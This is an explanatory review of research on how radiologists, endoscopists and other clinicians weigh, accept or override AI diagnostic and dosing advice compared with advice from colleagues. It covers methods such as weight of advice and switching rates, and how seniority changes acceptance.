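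The system also labelled some examinations as normal. Readers still sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 women recalled. Whether that justifies the recalls depends on how a service weighs a missed cancer against needless tests and worry. The referrals show that radiologists were often willing to override the system's normal label, though few of these overrides found a cancer.

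### Thresholds that move

Radiologists sometimes do the opposite and drop their own suspicions because the machine flags nothing. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They read the mammograms once without AI and again with it at least six weeks later, and held consensus discussions both times. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set.

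| After consensus | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study readers probably realised that this set contained many more cancers than ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer, and became more willing to recall women. This first change had nothing to do with AI. The AI's advice then partly reversed it. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and it flagged far fewer of these women than the radiologists did.

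When the readers could see the AI's result, they withdrew 168 flags and added only six. Of the withdrawals, 57 were wrong because the women had cancer. The readers withdrew flags for faint or ambiguous signs more readily than for clear ones. The session with AI always came second, so rereading the set could explain some of the changes, but it seems unlikely to explain why nearly all of them were withdrawals.

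These results suggest that radiologists do not simply distrust AI. Consensus meetings often declined to act on the AI's flags, while the readers in this study often accepted its assessment when it flagged nothing. Both lead to fewer recalls. To measure the AI's influence, a study should count both how often radiologists reject its flags and how often they withdraw their own when it flags nothing.

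The order of reading and the mix of cases also matter. In Sweden, examinations that only the AI had flagged made up a third of those sent to consensus. Members of a consensus meeting who discuss hundreds of AI flags and find cancer in about 1 per cent of them may come to expect nothing from the next one. That would be a reasonable response to experience, but it could make them less attentive to the few flags where cancer is present.

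A service can also set the recall threshold explicitly instead of leaving it to habit. In the later study from north-east Scotland, two or three senior readers reviewed the cases of women whom the AI had flagged but the original readers had decided not to recall. The researchers instructed the senior readers to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious ones. Similar choices may explain why the effect of AI on recall rates varies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six studies and found no consistent rise or fall in recall. It attributes the differences to the threshold and to how services settle disagreements, not to the algorithm.

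### Hiding who made the flag

If radiologists discount a flag because it comes from a machine, hiding its source should change what they do. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with mammograms from 220 women. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each case, the researchers randomized whether the first reading came from AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew the source. Marks from both sources looked the same on screen.

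Second readers corrected 19.1 per cent of the first reader's errors when they knew the source of the first reading and 13.6 per cent when they did not. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first, after controlling for whether the first reading was correct. The researchers interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinised the AI more closely.

The AI's errors may simply have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63 per cent of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those over benign masses. Even when two first readings are equally wrong, one may be easier to correct. A fairer test would show second readers the same mistake under both labels.

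The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and all 13 marks had come from the AI. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres, which fits the simple explanation that the readers looked at the mark and did not see a cancer. Prejudice against the AI may also have played a part, but the source of the mark was hidden in six of the 13 cases. Those readers might still have guessed it, because the AI made more false marks than the radiologists did.

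## Comparing advice from a machine and a colleague

Researchers can write a mistaken diagnosis or dose themselves and show it, in the same words, to two groups of clinicians, telling one group that it came from software and the other that it came from a colleague. If the groups' decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, the stated source must be the cause. The trial by Sossavi and colleagues did not attribute the same mistake to both sources.

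### One piece of advice, two names

A full version of the experiment goes like this:

1. Choose cases with a known answer, and write one right and one plausible wrong piece of advice for each.
2. Ask the participant for a first judgement and for their confidence in it.
3. Show the advice under the name of a program or a colleague, with the same wording, layout and claimed accuracy.
4. Ask for a final judgement.
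5. Randomise the name and the correctness separately, so that across participants every case appears with right and wrong advice from both sources.
6. Afterwards, ask what the participant thought of the advice and whether they believed the name on it, then explain the deception.

The name attached to the advice has to be assigned at random because people also guess at sources. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell AI advice from expert advice, yet 94 per cent preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. That could be prejudice in favour of experts, but the clinicians could equally have liked an answer first and then concluded that an expert must have written it.

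Participants also have to believe what they are told about who is advising them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment on charitable donations, everyone who chatted with a language model knew it was one, but only 64 per cent of those advised by a person believed they were talking to a person. If a third of the participants in a "colleague" group suspect that their adviser is software, the measured difference between the two groups will be too small.

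Asking clinicians for a first judgement may make them less likely to follow later advice, because someone who has just typed "normal" may want to stay consistent. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment in which people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanations before forming their own assessment. An experiment that records a first judgement may therefore underestimate how far clinicians follow software that shows its advice as soon as a scan opens. Researchers could measure the difference by adding a group that sees the advice immediately.

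### How far a dose moves

When the advice is a number, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a doctor treating dangerously low blood pressure first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute. The advice is 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.15:

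(0.15 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

The doctor has moved a quarter of the way. A weight of 0 means that the doctor did not move, and 1 means that the doctor adopted the advice. Other combinations are harder to interpret:

| First dose | Advice | Final dose | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.25 | The doctor went past the advice |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 | The doctor moved away from it |
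| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 2.00 | A tiny change looks enormous because the advice was so close |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Undefined (0/0) | The advice matched the first dose |

Researchers have to leave out cases where the advice matches the doctor's first dose, because the weight is undefined. Such advice may still make the doctor more confident, but only the confidence ratings would show that. Researchers commonly count weights above 1 as 1 and weights below 0 as 0, but this treats a doctor who moved away from the advice as one who ignored it. It is safer to choose the rule before collecting data, set a minimum distance between the first dose and the advice, and report how many answers fell outside the range. The mean weight can also mislead, because if half the doctors ignore the advice and half adopt it, the mean is 0.5 even though nobody compromised.

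A weight of 0.25 is not too low or too high in itself. How much weight the advice deserves depends on how accurate the doctor and the adviser are. Suppose neither errs systematically in one direction, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the doctor's and the adviser's errors, and *r* the correlation between those errors. The weight that minimises the average squared error is:

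best weight = (*s*₁² − *r s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂)

If the doctor and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the doctor's errors are twice as large as the adviser's and unrelated to them, the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8. If the doctor's errors are twice as large and their correlation with the adviser's is 0.5, the best weight is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1 − 2) = 1. The doctor should then adopt the advice outright, because combining it with the first estimate would not improve it.

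The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reprints the abstract reporting these findings.

When nobody knows the right dose, as is the case for many treatments, the weight of advice measures how much influence the advice had, but not whether that influence was good for the patient. A count of changed prescriptions is even less informative. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46 per cent) after seeing an AI's doses, but the count doesn't show how large the changes were, or how many physicians would have changed their minds after reviewing the case again without the AI's advice.

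### Switching between yes and no

When a diagnosis is either "cancer" or "no cancer", a doctor can't partly adopt the advice. For such diagnoses, researchers use a *switching rate*, which is the share of disagreements between the advice and the participant's first answer in which the participant switches to the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also counts only disagreements. The rate needs to be calculated separately for right and wrong advice, because switching corrects a mistake when the advice is right and creates one when it is wrong.

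*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate both rates. Twenty-two endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with and without AI. The paper classifies 1,034 pairs of answers.

| Answer without AI | AI's advice | Pairs | Answer changed with AI | Rate |
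|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 | 36% |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 20 | 29% |
| Right | Right | 640 | 11 | 2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 | 6% |

The bottom two rows show that endoscopists rarely changed an answer the AI agreed with. So most of the switching in the top two rows was probably due to the advice and not to second thoughts.

The endoscopists were not good at telling right advice from wrong. They switched to the AI's answer 36 per cent of the time when it was right and 29 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy still rose from 69 to 74 per cent, because the AI was wrong much less often than they were. Their accuracy would have been 85 per cent if they had followed the AI every time.

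Physicians using a language model switched more readily, and citations made a large difference. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), they adopted 64 per cent of the model's right answers when their own had been wrong, and gave up 35 per cent of their own right answers when the model was wrong.

| | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice |
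|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists with image-reading AI | 36% | 29% |
| Physicians with a language model | 64% | 35% |
| – with a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |
| – without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |

The physicians followed both right and wrong answers far more often when the answer came with a supporting citation, and the gap between the two rates narrowed from 26 percentage points to 12. They were more willing to believe the model but less able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. However, physicians judged whether a citation supported the answer. If they were the same physicians who used the model, those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to find the citation supportive. Attaching citations at random would settle whether the citations caused the change.

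Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin diagnosis that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong, but physicians did not show this pattern.

An experiment needs more participants if it measures switches to right advice and switches to wrong advice separately. Suppose each participant sees 20 cases, 15 with right advice and 5 with wrong advice, and gets 80 per cent right unaided. On average, each participant then has three chances to switch from a wrong answer to right advice and four chances to switch from a right answer to wrong advice. Detecting a difference between switching rates of 30 and 40 per cent takes about 360 chances for each named source of advice, machine or colleague.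 Each source therefore needs at least 120 participants to compare responses to right advice and 90 to compare responses to wrong advice. In practice it needs more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

### What doctors said and what they did

The best-known experiment of this kind in medicine is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training. Each participant got correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

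The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The stated source made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, but the correctness of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists were correct about 40 percentage points more often when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 38 points more often. The radiologists seem to have used the AI's advice about as much as other advice, despite rating it lower.

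The published estimates are too imprecise to rule out a twofold difference in the odds of a correct diagnosis between advice attributed to a machine and advice attributed to a colleague. Participants didn't give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, because the researchers wanted to study physicians who see advice before making up their own minds. A radiologist who gave the suggested wrong diagnosis might have reached it unaided, so we can't calculate how often the advice changed a diagnosis.

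Gaube and colleagues also grouped individuals by how they handled the two cases with wrong advice. About 28 per cent of radiologists got both cases wrong, and another 28 per cent got both right. Two cases per person are too few to distinguish gullible radiologists from critical ones. If every radiologist had the same fifty-fifty chance on each case, we would expect about 25 per cent in each group anyway.

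The follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gave physicians only correct advice. It varied the named source of the advice and whether a mark on the image showed the abnormality, and analysed 222 physicians' readings of six X-rays. Unlike in the earlier study, radiologists did not rate the AI's advice lower. The abstract reports higher ratings for AI advice, but the detailed results show almost no difference. On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated AI advice 0.02 points higher and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower.

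Diagnoses were slightly more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, by about 3 per cent for radiologists and 4 per cent for the other doctors. Neither difference was significant alone, but the effect was significant in a model that combined the groups. In that model, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis when the image had no mark, but raised them by only about 20 per cent when it had one. Radiologists were also a little more confident after advice labelled as AI. All the advice was correct, so a doctor who trusted AI blindly would have appeared to be better at diagnosis.

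In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had given, an AI's doses, or an AI's doses with an explanation. Fluid prescriptions differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 70 millilitres an hour with peers' doses, 90 with the AI's doses and 85 with the AI's doses and an explanation. Only the two differences with AI advice were statistically significant.

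The difference between 70 and 90 doesn't show that doctors trusted the AI more than their peers. It is small compared with the spread of the shifts, which had standard deviations of more than 80 for both sources. The peers' doses were also real and differed from the AI's, and advice that is further from a doctor's own dose can move the doctor further even if it is given less weight. In an invented example, doctors who move 70 millilitres towards peers' advice that is 140 away give it a weight of 0.5, while doctors who move 90 towards AI advice that is 300 away give it a weight of only 0.3.

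Nagendran and colleagues also found that doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow them more closely. Surveys can be just as poor a guide to behaviour. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, which suggests they would almost never change their answer. The endoscopists in Roser's study changed theirs in 34 per cent of disagreements, but they used different software for a different task and may have had different reasons to trust it.

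The donation experiment shows a similar mismatch. Participants judged the language model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but donated the same amounts whether the advice came from the model or a human. People who received no advice also donated the same amounts, so we can learn little from the lack of difference between model and human. Comparing two named sources of advice is only informative if the advice changes decisions, as it clearly did in Gaube's 2021 experiment.

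Labelling advice as coming from AI can slow people's decisions without changing them. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked 46 laypeople to agree or disagree quickly with advice about whether a bone was broken. They agreed with 82 per cent of right advice and 26 per cent of wrong advice, whether the advice supposedly came from AI or from other participants. But they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice labelled as AI. The researchers' model suggests that people wanted more evidence before either agreeing or disagreeing with it. The delay appeared again in a second experiment that attributed the human advice to expert radiologists. It is far too short to matter on a ward, but reading time is easy to record and might reveal more caution among clinicians with real responsibility.

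### Automation bias, algorithm aversion or stubbornness?

*Automation bias* is following wrong machine advice, or missing what the machine missed, because one relies on the machine. *Algorithm aversion* is giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Both definitions specify a cause, which a switching rate alone can't establish. Measuring automation bias also requires knowing how often people make the same mistake without the machine, and measuring algorithm aversion requires knowing how they treat the same advice from a human.

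Roser and colleagues list algorithm aversion as the probable factor in the 154 cases where an endoscopist kept a wrong answer although the AI was right. Yet the endoscopists might have ignored a colleague just as often. They kept 64 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI was right and 71 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong, which looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds. Earlier research cited by Gaube and colleagues (2021) suggests that people often discount advice from other people too.

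AI advice can also be compared with a conventional test instead of a colleague's advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, had 372 Danish primary care physicians make decisions about urinary tract infections before and after seeing a test result. Some read that the result was an AI prediction, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, the usual quick urine test. This design can separate reluctance about AI from reluctance to let any new result change a decision.

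The same caution applies to a recent trial on brain scans. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which was published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with an AI prediction, and one with a prediction plus marks on the image. The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases. Ignoring correct advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did.

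*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) is evidently an earlier account of the same experiment. In it, ignoring correct advice was associated with high uncertainty, and marks on the image made clinicians less likely to ignore correct advice. Yesil reports that correct advice with marks raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84 per cent compared with no AI.

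The finding depends partly on how often the AI was right. If an AI is right on 80 per cent of 50 scans, a clinician gets 40 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. Suppose the clinician ignores 15 per cent of the correct recommendations and follows 40 per cent of the wrong ones. That produces six errors from ignoring the AI and four from following it, even though the clinician is much worse at handling wrong advice. To work out which error will be more common, a hospital has to combine both rates with the accuracy of its own software.

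*Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals and six kinds of diagnostic task, also found that participants neglected AI advice more often than they relied on it too much. They answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average. Neither this study nor the brain scan trial compared the AI with a human adviser. The two studies are good evidence that clinicians underuse correct advice from machines, but they can't show that clinicians do so because the advice comes from a machine.

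Advice can also influence people who don't accept it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult cases. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 31.8 per cent they would have achieved by always following it.

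That comparison doesn't show that the advice helped, since physicians might have done equally well without it. But Sivaraman and colleagues found that when the advice was poor, plans close to the AI's suggestion were more often optimal than plans further from it. Some physicians seem to have taken a weak suggestion and improved it. If a study records only whether the final plan matched the advice, these decisions count as overrides, even though the AI may have contributed to them. Also recording how close the plan came to the advice would help capture that possible contribution.

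### Machine against colleague

In *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, medical students and ophthalmologists considered scenarios in which an AI and a clinician disagreed about surgery. When the AI advised against an operation, 77 to 79 per cent sided with it, but when it recommended one, 91 per cent sided with the clinician.

Averaged over the two scenarios, participants sided with the AI about 44 per cent of the time and with whichever adviser opposed surgery about 85 per cent of the time. This suggests that most people preferred not to operate. Either scenario alone would have pointed to strong trust in AI or strong distrust of it, so any study of open conflict should swap the two recommendations in this way. These were questionnaire answers, and siding against a real consultant may be harder.

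With doses, two advisers require a weight each:

final = first + *a* × (machine − first) + *b* × (colleague − first)

A single case isn't enough to estimate how much weight a doctor gives the machine's advice (*a*) and the colleague's (*b*). Suppose the first dose is 0.10, the machine advises 0.30, the colleague advises 0.20, and the doctor orders 0.20. The doctor may have adopted the colleague's dose (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) or moved halfway toward the machine's (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0). To estimate both weights by regression, researchers need many cases in which the two recommendations vary independently.

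*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game with one or two sources of advice, including AI and a human expert. In a separate part of the game, participants get a personal AI's advice only if they enter a code within a time limit. This distinguishes using advice already on the screen from making an effort to get it. The same distinction would be useful in hospitals, where a resident on night duty has to wake the attending for advice but can read the software's advice without any social risk.

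### From deferring to people to deferring to machines

We might expect clinicians who defer to seniors to defer to machines as well. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. Clinicians give up their own judgement when a senior disagrees with them.
2. They do so at least partly because they think the senior is more likely to be right.
3. They think the machine is as likely to be right as the senior.
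4. Believing that an adviser is probably right moves them as much when the adviser is a machine.
5. If they also yield to seniors to avoid a penalty for disagreeing, overriding a machine carries a similar penalty.

The simulator experiments, and the interviews held after them, support the claim that clinicians yield to seniors partly because they doubt themselves.

Clinicians differ on whether a machine's advice is as good as a senior colleague's. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians likened a second opinion from AI to asking a colleague with more expertise, others to asking a peer or a less expert colleague. An experiment should therefore ask participants how often they expect each adviser to be right. Otherwise, if participants give the machine's advice little weight, researchers can't tell whether they reasonably doubt its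 accuracy or dislike machines as such.

Same-advice experiments mainly test whether advice influences people as much when it comes from a machine as when it comes from a person, and Gaube's 2021 results suggest that it roughly does. But the human adviser in that experiment was only a label. An anonymous "experienced radiologist" has expertise but no past or future working relationship with the participants, and will never assess their performance. These experiments therefore measure informational influence and leave out most normative influence.

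Suppose residents switch to wrong advice 30 per cent of the time when it comes from software or an anonymous radiologist, and 60 per cent of the time when it comes from their own attending. An experiment that compared only software and the anonymous radiologist would find no difference, but this would not show that residents defer to software as much as they defer to their seniors.

These experiments also don't test whether overriding a machine carries a penalty, which would have to come from the people who support its use. An attending might ask why the resident ignored the alert, or a hospital might require a written reason for every override. The law may add to the pressure. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that these doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Residents who follow the software in a hospital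 that requires written reasons may be deferring to their employer. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of participants that a supervisor will review their overrides.

Even if every premise holds on average, the residents who defer most to seniors may not be the ones who defer most to machines. A resident who is afraid to contradict an attending may have no trouble overriding a machine's advice. Gaube's 2021 experiment can't show whether the two kinds of deference go together, because each participant saw advice attributed to only one source. Researchers would have to measure how often the same people switch to each source's advice when they disagree with it, with enough disagreements to make each rate reliable. With only ten disagreements per source, a resident who switches 40 per cent of the time in the long run could switch just once or as many as seven times.

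## How seniority affects the acceptance of machine advice

Measuring how readily one clinician follows machine advice takes many cases in which the two disagree, so researchers usually compare groups, often by seniority. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes the common expectation from earlier research that experts discount even good advice, while novices follow even bad advice. To test this, researchers need to measure how often clinicians switch to the machine's answer when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong.

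### Professors, residents and eardrums

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents. Senior residents are still in training, so only the professors are seniors in the usual hospital sense. Each participant classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with an AI's diagnosis on screen. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images and gave no explanation or confidence score.

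| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses made | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) |
| – and were correct | 48 of 50 | 152 of 157 | 179 of 188 |
| Overrode the AI | 26 (34%) | 30 (16%) | 48 (20%) |
| – and were correct | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

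Which group overrode the AI most often depends on whether the rate is a share of all diagnoses or only of disagreements. Junior residents had the highest rate across all diagnoses (9.6 per cent, against 8.7 for professors and 6.0 for senior residents), but they also disagreed with the AI far more often, which gave them more chances to override it. Professors overrode it in the largest share of disagreements.

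Even that comparison doesn't show who handled the advice well. Accepted advice led to a correct diagnosis in 95.9 per cent of cases, mainly because the AI was accurate, and the figure was nearly the same for all three groups. The groups differed more when they overrode the AI, with professors correct in 42 per cent of cases and junior residents in only 17 per cent.

### Were the professors right to override?

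Yi and colleagues don't give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, but their totals nearly determine how often the AI was right when it disagreed with a doctor. The three professors saw right advice 285 times and wrong advice 15 times. Their first diagnosis was correct 236 times and matched the AI's 224 times, so the AI must have been right in 61 or 62 of the 76 disagreements. The same reasoning gives somewhat wider ranges for the residents.

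| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 77–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 13–14% | 20–26% | 36–53% |

The professors were harder to persuade in both directions. They turned down more right advice than the residents did, but also more wrong advice.

By overriding the AI, the professors lost 13 or 14 correct diagnoses and gained 11, a net loss of two or three in 300. The junior residents lost between 32 and 40 and gained 8, a net loss of at least 24 in 500. The senior residents' net result was between a gain of four and a loss of two. The professors overrode the AI more, but lost few correct diagnoses overall as a result, so a hospital that wanted to prevent harmful overrides would do better to start with the junior residents.

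The professors still finished with an accuracy of 89.7 per cent, well below the AI's 95. Overrides explain only a small part of that gap. Professors abandoned 15 correct diagnoses in the second session, and at least 13 of these matched the AI's. Yi and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that people vary when they read the same image twice, which happened 33 times across all 13 participants. This is a better explanation than their suggestion that the AI may have misled some of the professors, because the AI can't have led them away from diagnoses that matched its own.

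That variation also affects the acceptance rates. The session with AI always came second, so someone who changed a diagnosis after three months might have done so without the AI. A control group that read the images twice without AI would show how many changes to expect from rereading alone.

Three professors are also a very small sample. If two of them had accepted the AI's diagnosis in 20 of 25 disagreements, as the junior residents did on average, and the third in only 10 of 26, the total would be 50 of 76. Differences of that size between individuals are common. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), nine clinicians received an AI's advice on radiation doses for lung cancer, and some changed none of their decisions while others changed all of them.

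The study's definition of a correct answer may also have worked against the professors. Two otologists labelled the images, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. The AI learned from images labelled in the same way. A professor who drew the line between healthy and diseased eardrums slightly differently from the otologists would therefore seem to make errors that the AI corrected.

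### Experts on Barrett's oesophagus

In Roser and colleagues' study of Barrett's oesophagus, endoscopists disregarded correct advice in nearly 16 per cent of all decisions. This figure has the same problem as an override rate based on all diagnoses, because the endoscopist and the AI already agreed in most of those decisions. The paper's counts allow a better comparison between the four experts and the 18 other endoscopists.

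| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 71% | 68% |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right answers given up after wrong advice | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

The experts were somewhat less willing to accept right advice, though the difference could be due to chance. Unlike the professors in Seoul, they followed wrong advice as often as the others did. If the difference is real, their extra overrides only made them less accurate.

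Roser and colleagues attribute the experts' behaviour to algorithm aversion, partly because experts were more likely to abandon a right answer that the AI supported. That finding is based on 11 changes, five by experts and six by others, and the eardrum study shows that such changes can easily happen without any aversion to the AI.

### What experience does to wrong advice

An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is the usual source for the claim that experience protects against wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

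| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of the mammograms wrong. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors the advice caused. As the review *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the radiologists were also responding to an invented system, and few hospitals would keep software that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

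In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. The AI raised a false alarm on half of the 20 scans. Without AI, three inexperienced residents rated the falsely flagged spots as "certainly" free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. After seeing the false alarms, they did so in only 7. For three general radiologists the number fell from 18 to 14, and for three specialist neuroradiologists it stayed at 19.

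The three groups judged these spots almost equally well without the AI, but the residents were more easily swayed from a judgement they had made with confidence. The AI also helped the residents much more than it helped the specialists, raising the share of aneurysms the residents found from 69 per cent to 100 per cent.

AI advice can also be wrong because it misses disease. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers caught 71 per cent of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when using an AI that had failed to mark them. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the same readers' accuracy rose from 21 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. Several of the readers in Kim's study assumed that the software would miss very little, and the study included no missed aneurysms. The specialists'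 resistance to false alarms may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a scan that the AI had wrongly left unmarked.

### Studies that break the pattern

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes ten studies that compared how experts and non-experts used an AI's advice. Experts followed it less than non-experts in five of the studies, and the other five found no clear relationship with expertise.

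The most direct contradiction comes from Sweden. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 pictures of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students, first without advice and then with diagnoses from an invented AI that was right on 18. They report two ratios for each group. One divides the right answers that people gave up after wrong advice by those they kept. The other divides the wrong answers that people kept despite right advice by those they corrected. Converting the ratios into percentages makes them easier to compare with the other studies:

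| Experience | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 48% | 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 50% | 55% |
| 6–10 years | 57% | 52% |
| 11 years or more | 60% | 47% |

Here the most experienced doctors were better than anyone else at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

The most experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 56 to 36 per cent on the three images with wrong advice, yet Hedman and colleagues conclude that the wrong suggestions did not mislead them. These doctors' first ratio was 0.9, but a ratio below 1 means only that they kept more right answers than they gave up, and they still gave up almost half. The three images were also unusually hard, which made the AI's mistakes harder to spot.

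In a study of everyday practice, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) found no clear difference by seniority in how often radiologists agreed with an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The study covered 117,063 scans signed by 389 radiologists at an American hospital system. When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists with more than 20 years since medical school agreed in 81 per cent of cases, and those with 6 to 10 years agreed in 87 per cent. Neither the differences between experience groups nor the trend across years was statistically significant.

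These are decisions about real patients, but nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the flag. Agreement therefore includes clots they would have found anyway, which can hide a large difference in acceptance. Suppose both groups would have diagnosed a clot unaided in 75 of every 100 flagged scans. The more experienced group would then have accepted the AI's advice in 6 of the remaining 25 cases, and the less experienced group in 12. All the signing radiologists were also fully qualified, so the comparison leaves out trainees, who differed most from specialists in the aneurysm study.

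### Four reasons to override

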